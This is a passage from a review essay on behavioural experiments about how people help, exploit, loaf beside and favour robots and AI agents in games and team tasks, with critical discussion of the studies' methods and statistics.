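*Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents* (Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) uses a game much closer to the worker and the jammed robot. The 401 participants moved around a grid of four rooms, collecting tokens. During each 90-second round, one of the two players became trapped behind doors of the wrong colour, and only the other player could free her, by entering the room. The instructions did not mention this. Helping earned nothing and took time away from collecting tokens.

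The researchers varied whether participants first received help. This tests upstream reciprocity, in which someone who has received help then helps a new person. Each partner was new, so participants could not repay the one who had freed them. The "human" partners were replays of earlier players' movements.

| Earlier experience | Freed a human | Freed a robot |
|---|---|---|
| No help received, rounds 1 to 4 | 16.4%, 26.9%, 34.3%, 37.3% | 25.7%, 28.6%, 32.9%, 35.7% |
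| Helped twice by a human, rounds 3 and 4 | 67.2%, 68.9% | 51.5%, 64.7% |
| Helped twice by a robot, rounds 3 and 4 | 66.7%, 73.9% | 48.5%, 54.5% |

People who had received help were far more likely to give it, and whether a human or a robot had helped them made no detectable difference. They helped humans more often than robots, at average rates of about 69% and 55%. Those who had received no help gave it to humans and robots at similar rates.

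Being freed taught participants how the doors worked, so gratitude is not the only explanation for the effect of earlier help. The most common main reason people gave for not helping was that they had not noticed the other player was trapped (32%). Another 13% said they did not know they could help, and only 8% said they did not care. The lack of a gap among people who had received no help may therefore partly reflect inattention, since someone who does not notice a trapped player cannot favour humans over robots. Hu and colleagues also ran the analysis without 45 people who never helped and said they had not noticed or did not know they could. Those who had received help from a robot still freed humans more often than robots.

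### Stuck robots in the street

*Peek into the 'White-Box'* describes two early robots that operated in public and needed help from strangers. Tweenbot had no sensors or navigation and reached its destination because passers-by helped it. The Autonomous City Explorer found its way by asking pedestrians for directions.

These successes do not show how many people walked past, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted them in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*. They built a robot that looked like a delivery robot and remotely drove it up to a puddle with leaves on a Sydney university campus, where it stopped as if unsure whether to continue. Passers-by who bent down and looked through its binocular-like lenses saw a request for help on a screen. They could help just by telling the robot that the way was clear.

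Individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, about 13,000 people passed in that time, so there was one episode of help for about every 450 people. The rate was about one in 930 on the busiest path and about one in 200 at the two quieter sites. These rates understate people's willingness to help, because the robot was not stuck the whole time and most people did not notice it.

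Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and moved on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it needed help but left it alone, mostly because it belonged to someone else or because they felt unqualified. A waving flag and a beep drew more glances but did not clearly increase help. Of those who helped, some felt sorry for the robot, some wanted it to learn, and one worried that "someone's delivery is going to be late".

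That last answer refers to a human who benefits, and many money games with bots have no such person. Helping a commercial robot also benefits its owner. Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, studied people in Tallinn who freed delivery robots stuck in the snow, and suggest that people may have helped partly because they saw the robots as cute and helpful. They also question the ethics of a business that relies partly on help from passers-by. Dobrosovestnova and Reinboth (2023), in *Helping-as-Work and Helping-as-Care*, consider such help both as unpaid labour for the company and as an expression of care.

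*Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) mentions a study in a US city in which some people helped stuck robots and others ignored them. *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia* (Byrne, 2026) reports that people in Philadelphia have kicked, graffitied and decapitated robots. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the arrest of a retired professor who was protesting peacefully against the fleet of robots in her neighbourhood. Her protest was against the fleet, so it is weak evidence of how she would treat a single robot in difficulty.

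### Cost, need and deservingness

The cost of helping can reconcile much of this evidence. Suppose that a person helps when

weight she puts on the recipient × benefit to the recipient > cost to herself

Suppose, for illustration, that a player values a token for another human at 0.6 of a token for herself, and a token for a bot at 0.1. If she must give up one token for the recipient to get two, she helps the human (1.2 is more than 1) but not the bot (0.2 is less than 1). If she must give up only a tenth of a token, she helps both. Players give up almost nothing by throwing the ball in Cyberball, so they can treat an agent and a human alike there while caring much less about the agent. In the money games, Helpers gave up half of their money or a whole token, and the difference in concern became visible.

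However, people do not always help a bot even when helping is easy. On the Sydney campus, helping took only a few words, and almost nobody did it. People first have to see that the bot needs something. In the token games, that need is hard to imagine, because a bot has no use for money and, in the experiments by Harrell and Traeger, had tokens of its own. A robot behind a locked door obviously needs help to continue its task, but a busy person may not look at it, whereas a player in a money game is directly asked to decide.

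People's willingness to help also depends on whether they think the bot deserves it. The agent in Cyberball had done nothing to justify its exclusion, and bots that had given tokens to others received more than bots that had refused. Beliefs about the situation can also override sympathy. In the game by Hu and colleagues, 26% of the reasons for not helping were that participants thought they were competing with the other player. A robot on their own side against a rival might have had a stronger claim to their help.

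These explanations come from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, and none of the experiments varied how much participants gave up by helping. Researchers could vary this in the trapped-robot game by paying participants for their tokens and lengthening the detour to the locked room. If people give less weight to robots than to humans, help for robots should decline at a shorter detour than help for humans.

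## Contributing and free-riding in groups that include bots

In a two-player game, a person can exploit a bot without hurting anyone else. In a team of three people and a bot, keeping her tokens would also cost the other two people money, so she may contribute out of concern for them even if she doesn't care about the bot.

Being in a group can also make it harder to tell what a bot contributes. If a player learns only that the other three members gave 200 tokens in total, the bot may have given 100 and the two humans 50 each, or the humans may have given all 200 and the bot nothing.

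### A bot hidden in the group's total

The public goods experiment by Mutzner and colleagues has both features. Its 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three humans and one bot. The researchers expected people to contribute less when the bot was labelled as an AI than when it was labelled as human, as they do in many two-player games.

Contributions were similar under both labels, starting at around 40 to 50 tokens and falling to around 30 to 40. People in groups with a supposed AI gave an estimated 0.40 tokens less than those in groups with a supposed human, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 tokens more.

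The researchers also ran an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The test checks whether the data rule out every difference larger than a chosen margin. They set the margin at five tokens, or 5% of what a player could give, and the data ruled out a larger difference in either direction.

People's contributions depended more on what had happened in the previous round. A participant gave 0.14 tokens more for each extra token that the others had contributed, apparently measured as an average per member, and 0.28 more for each extra token she had contributed herself. If the others raised their average by 50 tokens, she would give about seven more in the next round, which is a weak form of conditional cooperation.

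How strongly people responded to the rest of the group did not differ detectably between the two labels, but this result is much less precise than the one for the overall level. The estimated slope was 0.14 with a supposed AI in the group and 0.12 with only supposed humans. The data are compatible with a slope from about zero to 0.25 under the human label, so the experiment could have missed a response nearly twice as strong when people think everyone is human.

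### How much the equivalence result rules out

The researchers did not preregister the equivalence test, so they could have picked the margin after seeing the data. This matters little because the confidence interval does not depend on the margin.

A larger problem is that the test treated the 236 participants as independent, although they came from only about 80 groups and the three humans in each group influenced one another for ten rounds. An interval that accounted for this would probably be wider than the published one, but it would have to be more than a third wider to reach the five-token margin.

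Even if the interval is correct, it does not rule out a small machine penalty. Suppose people would give ten tokens less if all three partners were bots. If they reduced their contributions in proportion to the number of bots, a single bot would lower them by about three tokens, which is within the interval. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the human majority may have kept cooperation from falling. They contrast their result with a 2025 experiment in which Makovi and colleagues found a machine penalty among people who believed that all their partners were machines. Makovi and colleagues also tested whether sanctions could remove the penalty.

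Disbelief may also have hidden part of an effect. Among people who never doubted the description of their group, the regression put the human label's advantage at about three tokens, compared with one in the full sample. Chance could easily produce either figure, but the researchers report equivalence only for the full sample.

Whether the bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the previous average also made little difference to what people gave. They gave slightly more on average in groups with the fully cooperative bot and slightly less in groups with the bot that matched the average, but the lines for the three strategies largely overlapped. People may still care whether a bot contributes. A bot that gives 100 tokens instead of nothing raises the average of a participant's three partners by 33 tokens, and with a slope of 0.14 the participant would give only about five tokens more.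 The regression that compared the strategies also held the others' previous contributions constant. If those included the bot's, as the total on the screen did, the comparison removed the main way a generous bot could have influenced anyone.

Participants could see little of what the AI did. Most people with a supposed AI in their group thought it had contributed positively to the group's success, although in about a third of these groups it never contributed any tokens. They also thought of it more as a tool than as a teammate, but still contributed as much as everyone else.

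After the ten rounds, each participant played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone the researchers described as another member of the group, and predicted that partner's choice. Nearly half expected cooperation and cooperated, and about a quarter expected defection and defected. Between 10% and 20% exploited their partner, defecting even though they expected cooperation. Cooperation did not differ systematically between groups with and without a supposed AI. The partner could have been any member of the group, so these figures do not show how often people would exploit the bot.

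Mutzner and colleagues call their finding "bounded normative equivalence". People followed the same rules of give and take under both labels, but the finding is limited to a setting where nobody could trace a contribution to a member. Many real groups are like this. A worker on a large shared project may know how much the team has finished without knowing which parts an AI did. The finding is little guide to how people behave on a packing line where everyone can watch the robot get stuck.

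### Bots that change who plays with whom

In the experiments in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), people could see what each of their neighbours did. The 1,024 participants formed 64 networks of 16 people, each linked at first to four or five others, and played 30 rounds. In each round, a participant could cooperate by paying five cents per neighbour, and each neighbour then received ten cents. She had to treat all her neighbours alike, so, as in the four-player game, she could not single out a bot. Between rounds, a few randomly chosen people could make or break a link.

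In most of the networks, the researchers also gave every person a link to one bot, without telling them. Some bots always cooperated and others played tit-for-tat. Neither kind noticeably affected cooperation, which declined much as it did in networks without bots.

Tit-for-tat makes defection costly between two players, but a bot that punishes only its own neighbour has little influence when that person makes one choice for a whole group. People in this game had 5.4 neighbours on average, so defecting saved a person about 27 cents, while her tit-for-tat bot could retaliate only by withholding ten cents.

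Other bots always cooperated and also offered their neighbour a change of links, which she could refuse. This had a large effect, but its direction depended on the offer:

| What the bots offered | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A randomly chosen link to make or break | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to someone who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
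| The chance to cut a link to someone who had defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The payoffs help to explain the last row. A cooperator with three cooperative neighbours and two who defect pays 25 cents a round and receives 30, so she gains five. If she cuts her links to the two defectors, she pays 15 cents and still receives 30, so she gains 15. Each defector loses the ten cents she used to provide. As cooperators formed clusters, they gradually began to earn more than defectors, which happened in no other condition. The offers in the third row had the opposite effect because they also went to defectors, who gained new cooperators to exploit.

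With only eight networks per condition, starting rates varied by chance, and the most successful networks happened to start lowest. Some of their 19-point rise may be a return to the average starting rate of 68%. But the 43-point gap in the final round between these networks and those without bots is far too large to explain this way.

Shirado and Christakis also ran eight networks in which people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. The offers to cut links to defectors worked there too, which shows that people will take useful suggestions from a known bot. The researchers did not test known bots that merely cooperated, so we can't tell from these networks whether people contribute as readily to known bots as to people.

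In the second experiment, each network of 16 people had just one bot, with five links, and cooperation was again much higher than without bots. The bot dropped neighbours who defected and sought out cooperators instead. It then offered these cooperators the chance to cut their own links to defectors, and once all their neighbours were cooperating, it introduced them to more cooperators. Such introductions had done harm when bots made them from the start, but they helped once the defectors had been isolated.

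Other network experiments have had mixed results with bots that always cooperate. According to the review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a few hidden bots of this kind can raise cooperation if they are spread widely through the network, but in other experiments even well-spread hidden bots had no effect. Groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of humans. When people knew that bots were present but not which players they were, the bots' direct neighbours cooperated slightly more, but the network as a whole did not. People thus seem less influenced by a bot's cooperation when they know it comes from a bot, though these experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the label.

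### Exploiting reliable partners without a machine label

People also take advantage of cooperative bots when they think the bots are human. In an experiment in Toulouse, groups of five players searched a grid of 225 cells, each hiding a value from 0 to 99. In each of 20 rounds, each player opened three cells, added their values to her score and rated each cell from zero to five stars. The grid then showed everyone which cells had collected the most stars. The player with the highest total score over the session earned 20 euros, the second 15 and the others 10.

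Honest ratings help the group find the best cells, and a player can use others' ratings whether or not she rates honestly herself. Because pay depended on rank, she also had a reason to mislead the others by giving stars to poor cells, which is a kind of free-riding on information.

Of the 185 participants, 70 played with one another. The other 115 each played with four bots but believed they were playing with the people around them. Honest bots gave more stars to better cells, and deceptive bots gave more stars to worse ones. On average, participants scored 0.56 out of a maximum of 1 with four honest bots and 0.31 with four deceptive ones. They also relied more on the stars when the stars were reliable, so they seem to have noticed how cooperative their group was.

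People gave deceptive ratings more often when there were more honest bots. This fits the definition of exploitation, since these people defected while relying on the others to cooperate. It also means that people can exploit a dependable partner even when it isn't labeled as a machine. In the American experiments by Karpus and colleagues, some people exploited humans too, though fewer than exploited AI agents.

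Two other results from the same experiment complicate this account. People were most honest in a fifth condition, with bots designed to maximise the group's score, and those bots also gave very reliable ratings. People in all-human groups deceived one another about as much as people with four honest bots did, although ratings in the all-human groups were less reliable. Also, only ten people were grouped with four honest bots and ten with four deceptive ones, so two or three people behaving differently in either condition would shift its percentage by 20 or 30 points.

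### Working less beside a robot

In a team task, people contribute effort instead of tokens. Psychologists use the term social loafing for putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. It is close to free-riding, but people can loaf without intending to, and observers usually have to infer effort from its results.

Corgnet and colleagues measured output on a small assembly line. Three workers took 12-second turns filling in their own colour on a grid, and each correct cell was worth a cent. In half of the groups, a program described in the instructions as a robot replaced one worker and matched the average human output. Some groups shared their earnings equally, while in others each worker kept the earnings from her own output. Each of the four combinations had 48 people.

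People in groups with a robot produced 8.3 cents less per five-minute period, roughly 2% of their output. The estimated drops under team pay (9.6 cents) and individual pay (7.5 cents) are close, and neither is statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. The researchers nevertheless emphasise that the drop was greater under team pay. *Peer effects in an automated world* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2023), the later journal article, again concludes that the loss is greatest under team pay.

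Better evidence that team pay matters is that the more altruistic participants reduced their output more than the others. The researchers identified them by how they chose to divide money with another person before leaving. Under team pay, these people produced 15.8 cents less when a robot was in the group, while the others produced about six cents less, a difference that could be chance. Altruistic workers had less reason to work hard with a robot in the group, since a third of every cent they added to the team's earnings went to it.

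Under team pay, people in the second position also produced 35 cents more when a human was next in line than when the robot was. Under individual pay, the difference was only five cents. Corgnet and colleagues attribute this to social pressure from the next human. However, people in these groups who had a human after them had the robot before them, and vice versa, so who came before them could account for some of the gap. The estimate also rests on just 68 observations.

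Open free-riding was rare. Participants could browse the internet instead of working, but only two of the 96 people on team pay did so throughout. The short turns probably gave people little chance to slack off, and a longer or duller task might show a larger effect.

A robot on a production line may also change how the humans treat each other. *Prosocial behavior among human workers in robot-augmented production teams* (Gorny, Renner and Schäfer, 2023) reports an experiment in which pairs of people assembled parts for electric motors in a training factory. Between their two stations, the middle step was done either by visible robots or by a station with the robots switched off and out of sight. Afterwards, one person could give money to the other or take some away. People who had worked with the visible robots were more generous to their human colleague, although the researchers call the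 evidence only suggestive. The researchers had expected that people might value their earnings less after a robot had helped to produce them, and so share more freely, but found no clear sign of this. The workers with robots assigned more responsibility for the work to themselves and each other, and less to the robot. Harrell and Traeger, by contrast, found that people cooperated less with a human after playing with a bot. Sharing a task with another person while a robot helps may have a different effect from facing a bot alone.

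### Checking what a robot has already checked

Researchers can measure effort more closely in inspection work. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred, and the students had to move a small window over them to see any part clearly. This let the researchers record how long each student searched and how much of each board they uncovered.

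Twenty-two of the students worked alone. The other 20 received boards on which a robot arm had apparently marked the defects, and had to find any it had missed. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the task and then missed five of the last 24.

The students who worked with the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, and those who worked alone found 4.23. But both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about 90% of each board. They also gave similar ratings of their effort and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people with a robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. The difference in detection is significant on a one-tailed test but would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-tailed test.

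People saved neither time nor movement, so this was free-riding only if they left work to the robot to save attention. There are also two reasons to think that much of their behaviour was reasonable, or at least had little to do with having a partner.

One is the robot's record of marking 72 defects in a row. A robot that missed 4% of defects would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of doing that, so someone who had watched this one could fairly expect it to miss no more than about one defect in the last block. Searching the unmarked parts of a board had become far less likely to find a defect. Relaxing was a mistake for the students only because the researchers had arranged for the robot to get much worse without warning.

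The other reason is that people overlook things they rarely find. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes this "low-prevalence effect" in baggage and mammogram screening. The students who worked alone had found defects throughout the task, while those with the robot had seen 240 images without an unmarked defect. People working alone on boards with hardly any defects might have become just as inattentive, and the experiment would have needed such a group to separate the effect of rarity from that of teamwork.

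That study also had no human partner for comparison, and people reduce their effort after reliable humans too. In Cymek's later experiment, inspectors who could see a human colleague's marks searched for less time than the colleague had, though they found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. When they could not see the marks, they showed no sign of loafing. In an earlier study that Cymek reviews, people spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable person, but not when they followed a less reliable one. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), whose experiment Cymek and colleagues describe, compared human and robot partners. People filled gift bags as quickly and accurately with either partner as they did alone, although those with a robot tended to report the least effort. These findings don't suggest that people loaf much more because a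 partner is a machine.

Loafing can still undo part of the benefit of a second check. If two inspectors each find 70% of defects independently, together they find 91%, since both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second inspector relaxes and finds only half of what the first missed, the total falls to 85%. In the circuit-board experiment, the robot and the students together caught about 98% of defects, compared with 80% for students working alone. The loss of attention led to about one more missed defect in 320 boards.

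How people use the effort they save is a better sign of free-riding than the saving itself. Cymek and Manzey (2022) gave participants a quality check that a reliable human partner had already done, and a second task that only they did. Participants cut back on the check but put no more effort into their own task, which looks more like loafing than a sensible division of labour. In the advertising teams in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), by contrast, people paired with an AI agent made about 60% fewer direct edits to the text than people paired with another human, but edited more images and submitted 50% more advertisements each. They left part of the writing to the agent and used the time to produce more.

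## Bots as teammates against a rival team

When two packing lines, each with workers and robots, compete for a weekly bonus, a worker may start to think of the robots on her own line as "us" and the people on the other line as "them". Ingroup favouritism means treating members of one's own group (the ingroup) better than members of another group (the outgroup). People do this even when an experimenter has assigned them to groups at random.

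In the competition, the worker deals with four kinds of player: humans on her own side, robots on her own side, rival humans and rival robots. She will probably treat her human colleagues best and the rival robots worst. How she treats her own side's robots compared with the rival humans shows whether a player's side matters more to her than whether the player is human. This comparison is harder to predict because people often see robots as outsiders to begin with, according to earlier research that *scammed by robots* (2025) summarises.

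### Who gets the loudest noise

In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) had 81 students in New Mexico play a price-guessing game. Four students came to each session and formed two teams, each with two humans and two robots in matching armbands. A team's answer was the average of its members' guesses, and the team closest to the true price won the round.

One member of the winning team then gave a blast of noise to each of the eight players, including herself. She could choose volumes from 80 decibels, about as loud as ordinary piano practice, to 135, about as loud as a live rock band. In fact, a program simulated the other players' guesses, and no participant heard more than 100 decibels.

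A participant had to choose a different volume for each player, so she could spare one only by giving another more. If she used the eight quietest levels, from 80 to 115 decibels, these are the averages that two different priorities would produce:

| Priority | Own humans | Own robots | Rival humans | Rival robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own side first, then humans | 82.5 | 92.5 | 102.5 | 112.5 |
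| Humans first, then own side | 82.5 | 102.5 | 92.5 | 112.5 |

Participants' choices fitted the first row. They gave softer noise to their own robots than to rival humans, though they still favoured humans over robots. A player's team had a larger effect (partial eta squared of 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1) than whether the player was human or a robot (0.18).

In several versions of the game, people favoured the humans and robots on their own team over their rivals. *Some are more equal than others* (Fraune, Šabanović and Smith, 2020) found this among 102 participants, whether humans were a minority, half or a majority of the team. The robots in the earlier studies were less than a foot tall and shaped like an upside-down cup, with a head and two eyes. *Ties That Bind* (Collins, Fraune and colleagues, 2024) repeated the game in Japan and found the same preference. The Japanese participants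 treated robots more positively than Americans did, which fits the finding in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* that people in Japan cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans.

### What the noise measures

In most money games, a bot loses nothing when people treat it badly. In this study, Fraune told participants that the robots heard much as humans do and that the noise was about as unpleasant for them. Participants rated how much pain each player felt on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages of about 3.4 for humans and 3.7 for robots did not differ significantly. A belief that robots could not suffer from the noise is therefore unlikely to explain why they got louder noise, unless participants were repeating what they had been told.

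Retaliation could also explain the noise that rivals received, because the program made blasts from rivals louder on average than blasts from teammates. But in an earlier study that Fraune cites, people gave their own side softer noise before they had heard any themselves.

Participants may also have spared their own robots out of self-interest, to help their team win. They assigned the noise just before the next round, and a loud blast might distract whoever heard it. A distracted teammate could spoil the team's average guess, and if the team lost, a rival would choose the next volumes. People gave softer noise to robot teammates they found more useful (a correlation of −0.33), which fits this explanation, but people may also feel more loyal to a useful teammate.

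Because participants could not give two players the same volume, someone who barely preferred her own robot to a rival human had to rank them, just as someone with a strong preference did. The effect sizes therefore partly reflect how consistently participants ranked the players, and they do not show how much harm people would do to a human to protect a robot. Some participants might have given everyone the same volume if the rules had allowed it.

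Participants' ratings suggest that they did not feel much warmer toward their own robots than toward rival humans. Both ratings here are on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Liking | Feeling part of a group with them |
|---|---|---|
| Own humans | 6.20 | 5.41 |
| Own robots | 5.64 | 4.49 |
| Rival humans | 5.57 | 3.73 |
| Rival robots | 5.32 | 3.59 |

Participants liked their own robots and the rival humans about equally, but felt more part of a group with the robots, so people can apparently side with a machine against a person without liking the machine more.

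Whether a player was human also affected the ratings more within a participant's own team. Participants felt 0.92 points closer to human teammates than to robot teammates, but only 0.14 points closer to human rivals than to robot rivals. Fraune offers two explanations. People tend to see outsiders as alike, and they may see a robot as a less typical member of their own team, which gets fewer of the benefits of belonging. But for noise in the 2020 study, the gap between humans and robots was about as large among rivals as among teammates.

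### Humanlike and machine-like robots

Fraune varied the robots to see whether people would side only with a machine that resembled a person. For 45 participants, the robots were Naos, small humanoids that sat on a table and greeted their teammates in English. For the other 36, they were iRobot Creates, which have the same round body as a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The Creates stayed on the floor and beeped.

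In both groups, people spared their own robots at the expense of rival humans, and the kind of robot made no detectable difference to this. However, the overall gap between humans and robots was smaller with the Naos. Participants felt less positive toward their own beeping robots (3.05 out of 7) than toward rival humans (3.84), whereas the Naos scored about the same as rival humans.

The evidence that people treat humanlike robots more like humans is fairly weak. The difference in noise only just reached statistical significance, and Fraune tested eight hypotheses on each of a dozen measures, so chance should have produced a few such results. The effect of a player's team is far too large and consistent to be explained this way. The Naos also differed from the other robots in body, speech and position in the room, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

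### Feelings about a teammate's win or a rival's loss

In *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, de Jong, Hortensius and colleagues (2021) studied favouritism another way, by asking people in four online experiments how they felt about what happened to each player. They report 361 participants in total, but the samples they analysed add up to 298. The first two experiments had only supposedly human players, and the last two, with 87 and 93 people, added robots.

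Participants played a reaction-time game in teams of two. The team that responded faster on average won five points, and the other lost two. After each round, participants rated how good and how bad each player's result made them feel, from 0 to 1. The researchers counted feeling good about a player's win, or bad about a player's loss, as empathy. They counted feeling good about a player's loss as schadenfreude.

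In the third experiment, participants believed they were playing with one human and two Cozmos, small toy robots with a mechanical design. They played ten rounds with each of the three as their teammate, so a robot that was a teammate in one set of rounds was a rival in another. This separates people's response to a robot from their response to its side. In the table, zero means that people felt the same about a player's result as about the same result for themselves:

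| | Felt good when the player won | Felt bad when the player lost | Felt good when the player lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teammate | +0.01 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Robot teammate | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Rival human | −0.38 | −0.34 | +0.35 |
| Rival robot | −0.38 | −0.35 | +0.34 |

People felt about a teammate's result almost as they did about their own, with little difference between human and robot teammates. They enjoyed a rival's loss equally in both cases. Results were similar in the fourth experiment, which used Nao robots instead of Cozmos.

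The ratings may not measure feelings about the players at all, although they seem to show more equality between humans and robots than the noise experiments did. A participant always won when her teammate won and when her rivals lost, so someone who cared only about her own score would feel good about both. In the second experiment, people rated a teammate's win at 0.74 and the rivals' loss in the same rounds at 0.68. After a defeat, they rated a teammate's loss at 0.36 and the rivals' win at 0.30. Participants could have produced nearly all of this pattern by rating the round and ignoring who the players were, in which case humans and robots would score alike.

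To test whether people feel for a robot teammate, an experimenter could change the outcome for one player alone, such as by taking away the robot's bonus without changing the team's score. If people felt as bad about this as about a human teammate's loss, that would be much better evidence of empathy.

Some participants also doubted the description of the players, who appeared on screen only as animal avatars. In an exploratory analysis, people who believed they were playing with a Cozmo felt less empathy and less schadenfreude toward it, while those who believed they were playing with a Nao felt more of both. The near-equality in the table may therefore be partly due to people who thought the robots were human.

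The two sets of experiments also suggest different sources for the favouritism. In the reaction-time game, people who identified strongly with their team took more pleasure in the rivals' losses, and identification affected feelings about rivals much more than feelings about teammates. De Jong and colleagues conclude that the favouritism came from increased dislike of the other side. In Fraune's experiment, people gave softer noise to teammates they felt closer to, but their feelings about rivals had no detectable relation to the noise they gave them. Fraune attributes the favouritism to attachment to one's own side. Neither game can show which explanation is right, because the reaction-time game tied every rival's loss to the participant's own win, and Fraune's game forced participants to give somebody the loud noise.

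### Rivals who can be blamed

De Jong and colleagues did find one difference between rival humans and rival robots. The game marked one member of each team as the slower player, and therefore to blame for a defeat. In the experiment with Cozmos, participants felt slightly better about a rival human's loss if that person had been the slower player (0.37, against 0.32 for the faster one), but they made no such distinction between rival robots.

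People may take extra pleasure in a human's failure because they think the human deserved it, an idea they may not apply to a robot. However, the difference is small and did not appear in the experiment with Naos. De Jong and colleagues also looked for effects of blame in several other comparisons, so the exception could easily be due to chance.

A later experiment also supports the idea. In *Friend, Foe, or Bot*, Zhunis, Pan and colleagues (2026) had 240 people play StarHarvest, an online resource game. In each match, two teams of one human and one bot each competed. Some participants knew which players were bots, while others believed that everyone was human. The bots followed one of four strategies. The results below come from a review of the paper in the CHI 2026 map, a collection of reviews of papers from that conference. The review describes the direction of the effects but not their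 size.

Participants often did the opposite of what their bot teammate did. If it was aggressive, for example, they might hold back. The review calls this compensation and treats it as a form of unspoken coordination within the team. The researchers had expected people to imitate the bot or to answer a rival's moves in kind.

When participants believed the bots were people, they also retaliated against players who had done nothing to them. After a rival human made a hostile move, they took some of their revenge on that rival's bot teammate. A team label can therefore lead people to punish one member for another's actions.

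When participants in StarHarvest knew which players were bots, they treated the bots less as full teammates and held them less responsible for their moves. They directed more of the conflict at the humans paired with the bots. These humans did not control the bots' moves, so they may have taken blame for choices they had not made.

Zhunis and colleagues caution that the bots' strategies were not always clear in play, so participants may not have noticed what kind of bot they had. The sample is also smaller than the number of participants suggests, because each match used two people. There were 120 matches, or about 15 for each combination of strategy and disclosure if the researchers divided them evenly. Players also could not talk to one another, whereas a worker in a real team could explain that she had not told the robot to do what it did.

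### A robot teammate is still not a human teammate

People may not accept a bot as a full team member when an experimenter assigns it to their team, as the ratings in Fraune's experiment suggest. Preliminary findings in *Exploring Human-Conversational Agent Team Dynamics* (Oberhofer, Seeber and Maier, 2024) suggest that people also see conversational agents as team members to a lesser degree than they do humans.

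Team size may matter. *Would you trust an AI team member* (2024) reports that people identified less with their team when paired with an AI than when paired with another human. In teams of three, trust within the team did not differ between those with an AI and those without. A human teammate may give people somebody to identify with, which would fit Mutzner and colleagues' finding that contributions were normal in groups of three people and one bot.

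Belonging to the team can also count against a robot. People often judge a group member who breaks the group's norms more harshly than an outsider who does the same, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. *The black sheep effect* (2019) tested this with 72 people who did a visual tracking task with advice from two Nao robots, one from their own group and one from another. Participants rated a disagreeable robot from their own group less favourably than one from the other group. They were also more likely to trust the robots when both disagreed with them, which suggests that they counted each robot's opinion.

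A worker might therefore defend her line's robot against the other line and still be harder on it when it fails. The noise experiments could not show this, because participants saw only their team's average guess and could not tell whether a robot had performed badly.

Competing against a rival team does not necessarily change how a teammate's label affects people's work. In *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026), each team member had a separate segment of a task, and participants could see their teammates' segments and do some of the work there. All the teammates were programs that behaved in the same way, but the researchers labelled some as artificial and gave others humanlike cues. Participants did about a third less of this extra work for the humanlike teammates than for those labelled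 artificial. The difference was similar whether participants received a fixed payment or competed against another team.

Taking over part of a teammate's task is different from giving her something, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the money games, in which people help humans more than bots. Getu and colleagues suggest that people get less personal satisfaction from helping when the teammate seems human. Or people may hesitate to interfere with a person's work because it might look like criticism, which they would not worry about with a program. In either case, doing extra work on a bot's segment is weak evidence that people care about the bot.

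People can therefore favor a robot on their own team over rival humans when someone has to lose out, but they still put their human teammates first and hold humans more responsible for what happens. These experiments don't show whether being on the same team also protects a cooperative bot from exploitation, because none compared how people exploit a bot on their own team with how they exploit one that belongs to no team. For example, a worker who would never let the other line damage her robot might still leave most of the packing to it.

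## What people do when their own group falls short

Suppose a packing line with three workers and three robots is behind on its weekly target, and nobody gets a bonus unless the line reaches it. A worker can slow down because the others are not doing their share either. She can also work harder to make up the shortfall, or blame the robots and stop freeing them when they jam.

When their own group falls short, people may withdraw, compensate or blame. People who withdraw contribute less because others have done so, which is a form of conditional cooperation, while people who compensate contribute more. Both responses affect the whole group, whereas blame singles out particular members. Blame can remain an opinion, such as a low rating of a robot, or it can change behaviour, as when a worker refuses to be paired with that robot again. People can also combine these responses, for example by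 blaming the robots while covering for them.

Nobody appears to have published a full test of whether failure changes how people treat bots. An experimenter would need to make groups fail or succeed at random, label the same teammates as bots or as humans, and then observe what people do. The closest studies each do part of this, and several measured only opinions.

### Why a target gives people a reason to compensate

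In the four-player public goods game, contributing costs a player the same whatever the others give. If the others cut their contributions, a player has no new financial reason to give more, and she may want to give less, either to reciprocate or to avoid earning less than they do. Mutzner and colleagues found that people responded about equally to low group contributions under both labels.

Incentives change when a group must reach a target. Researchers study this with the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group tries to avoid a shared loss. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which six players each start with 40 units of experimental money. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units by the end,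 all players keep what they have left. If it does not, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

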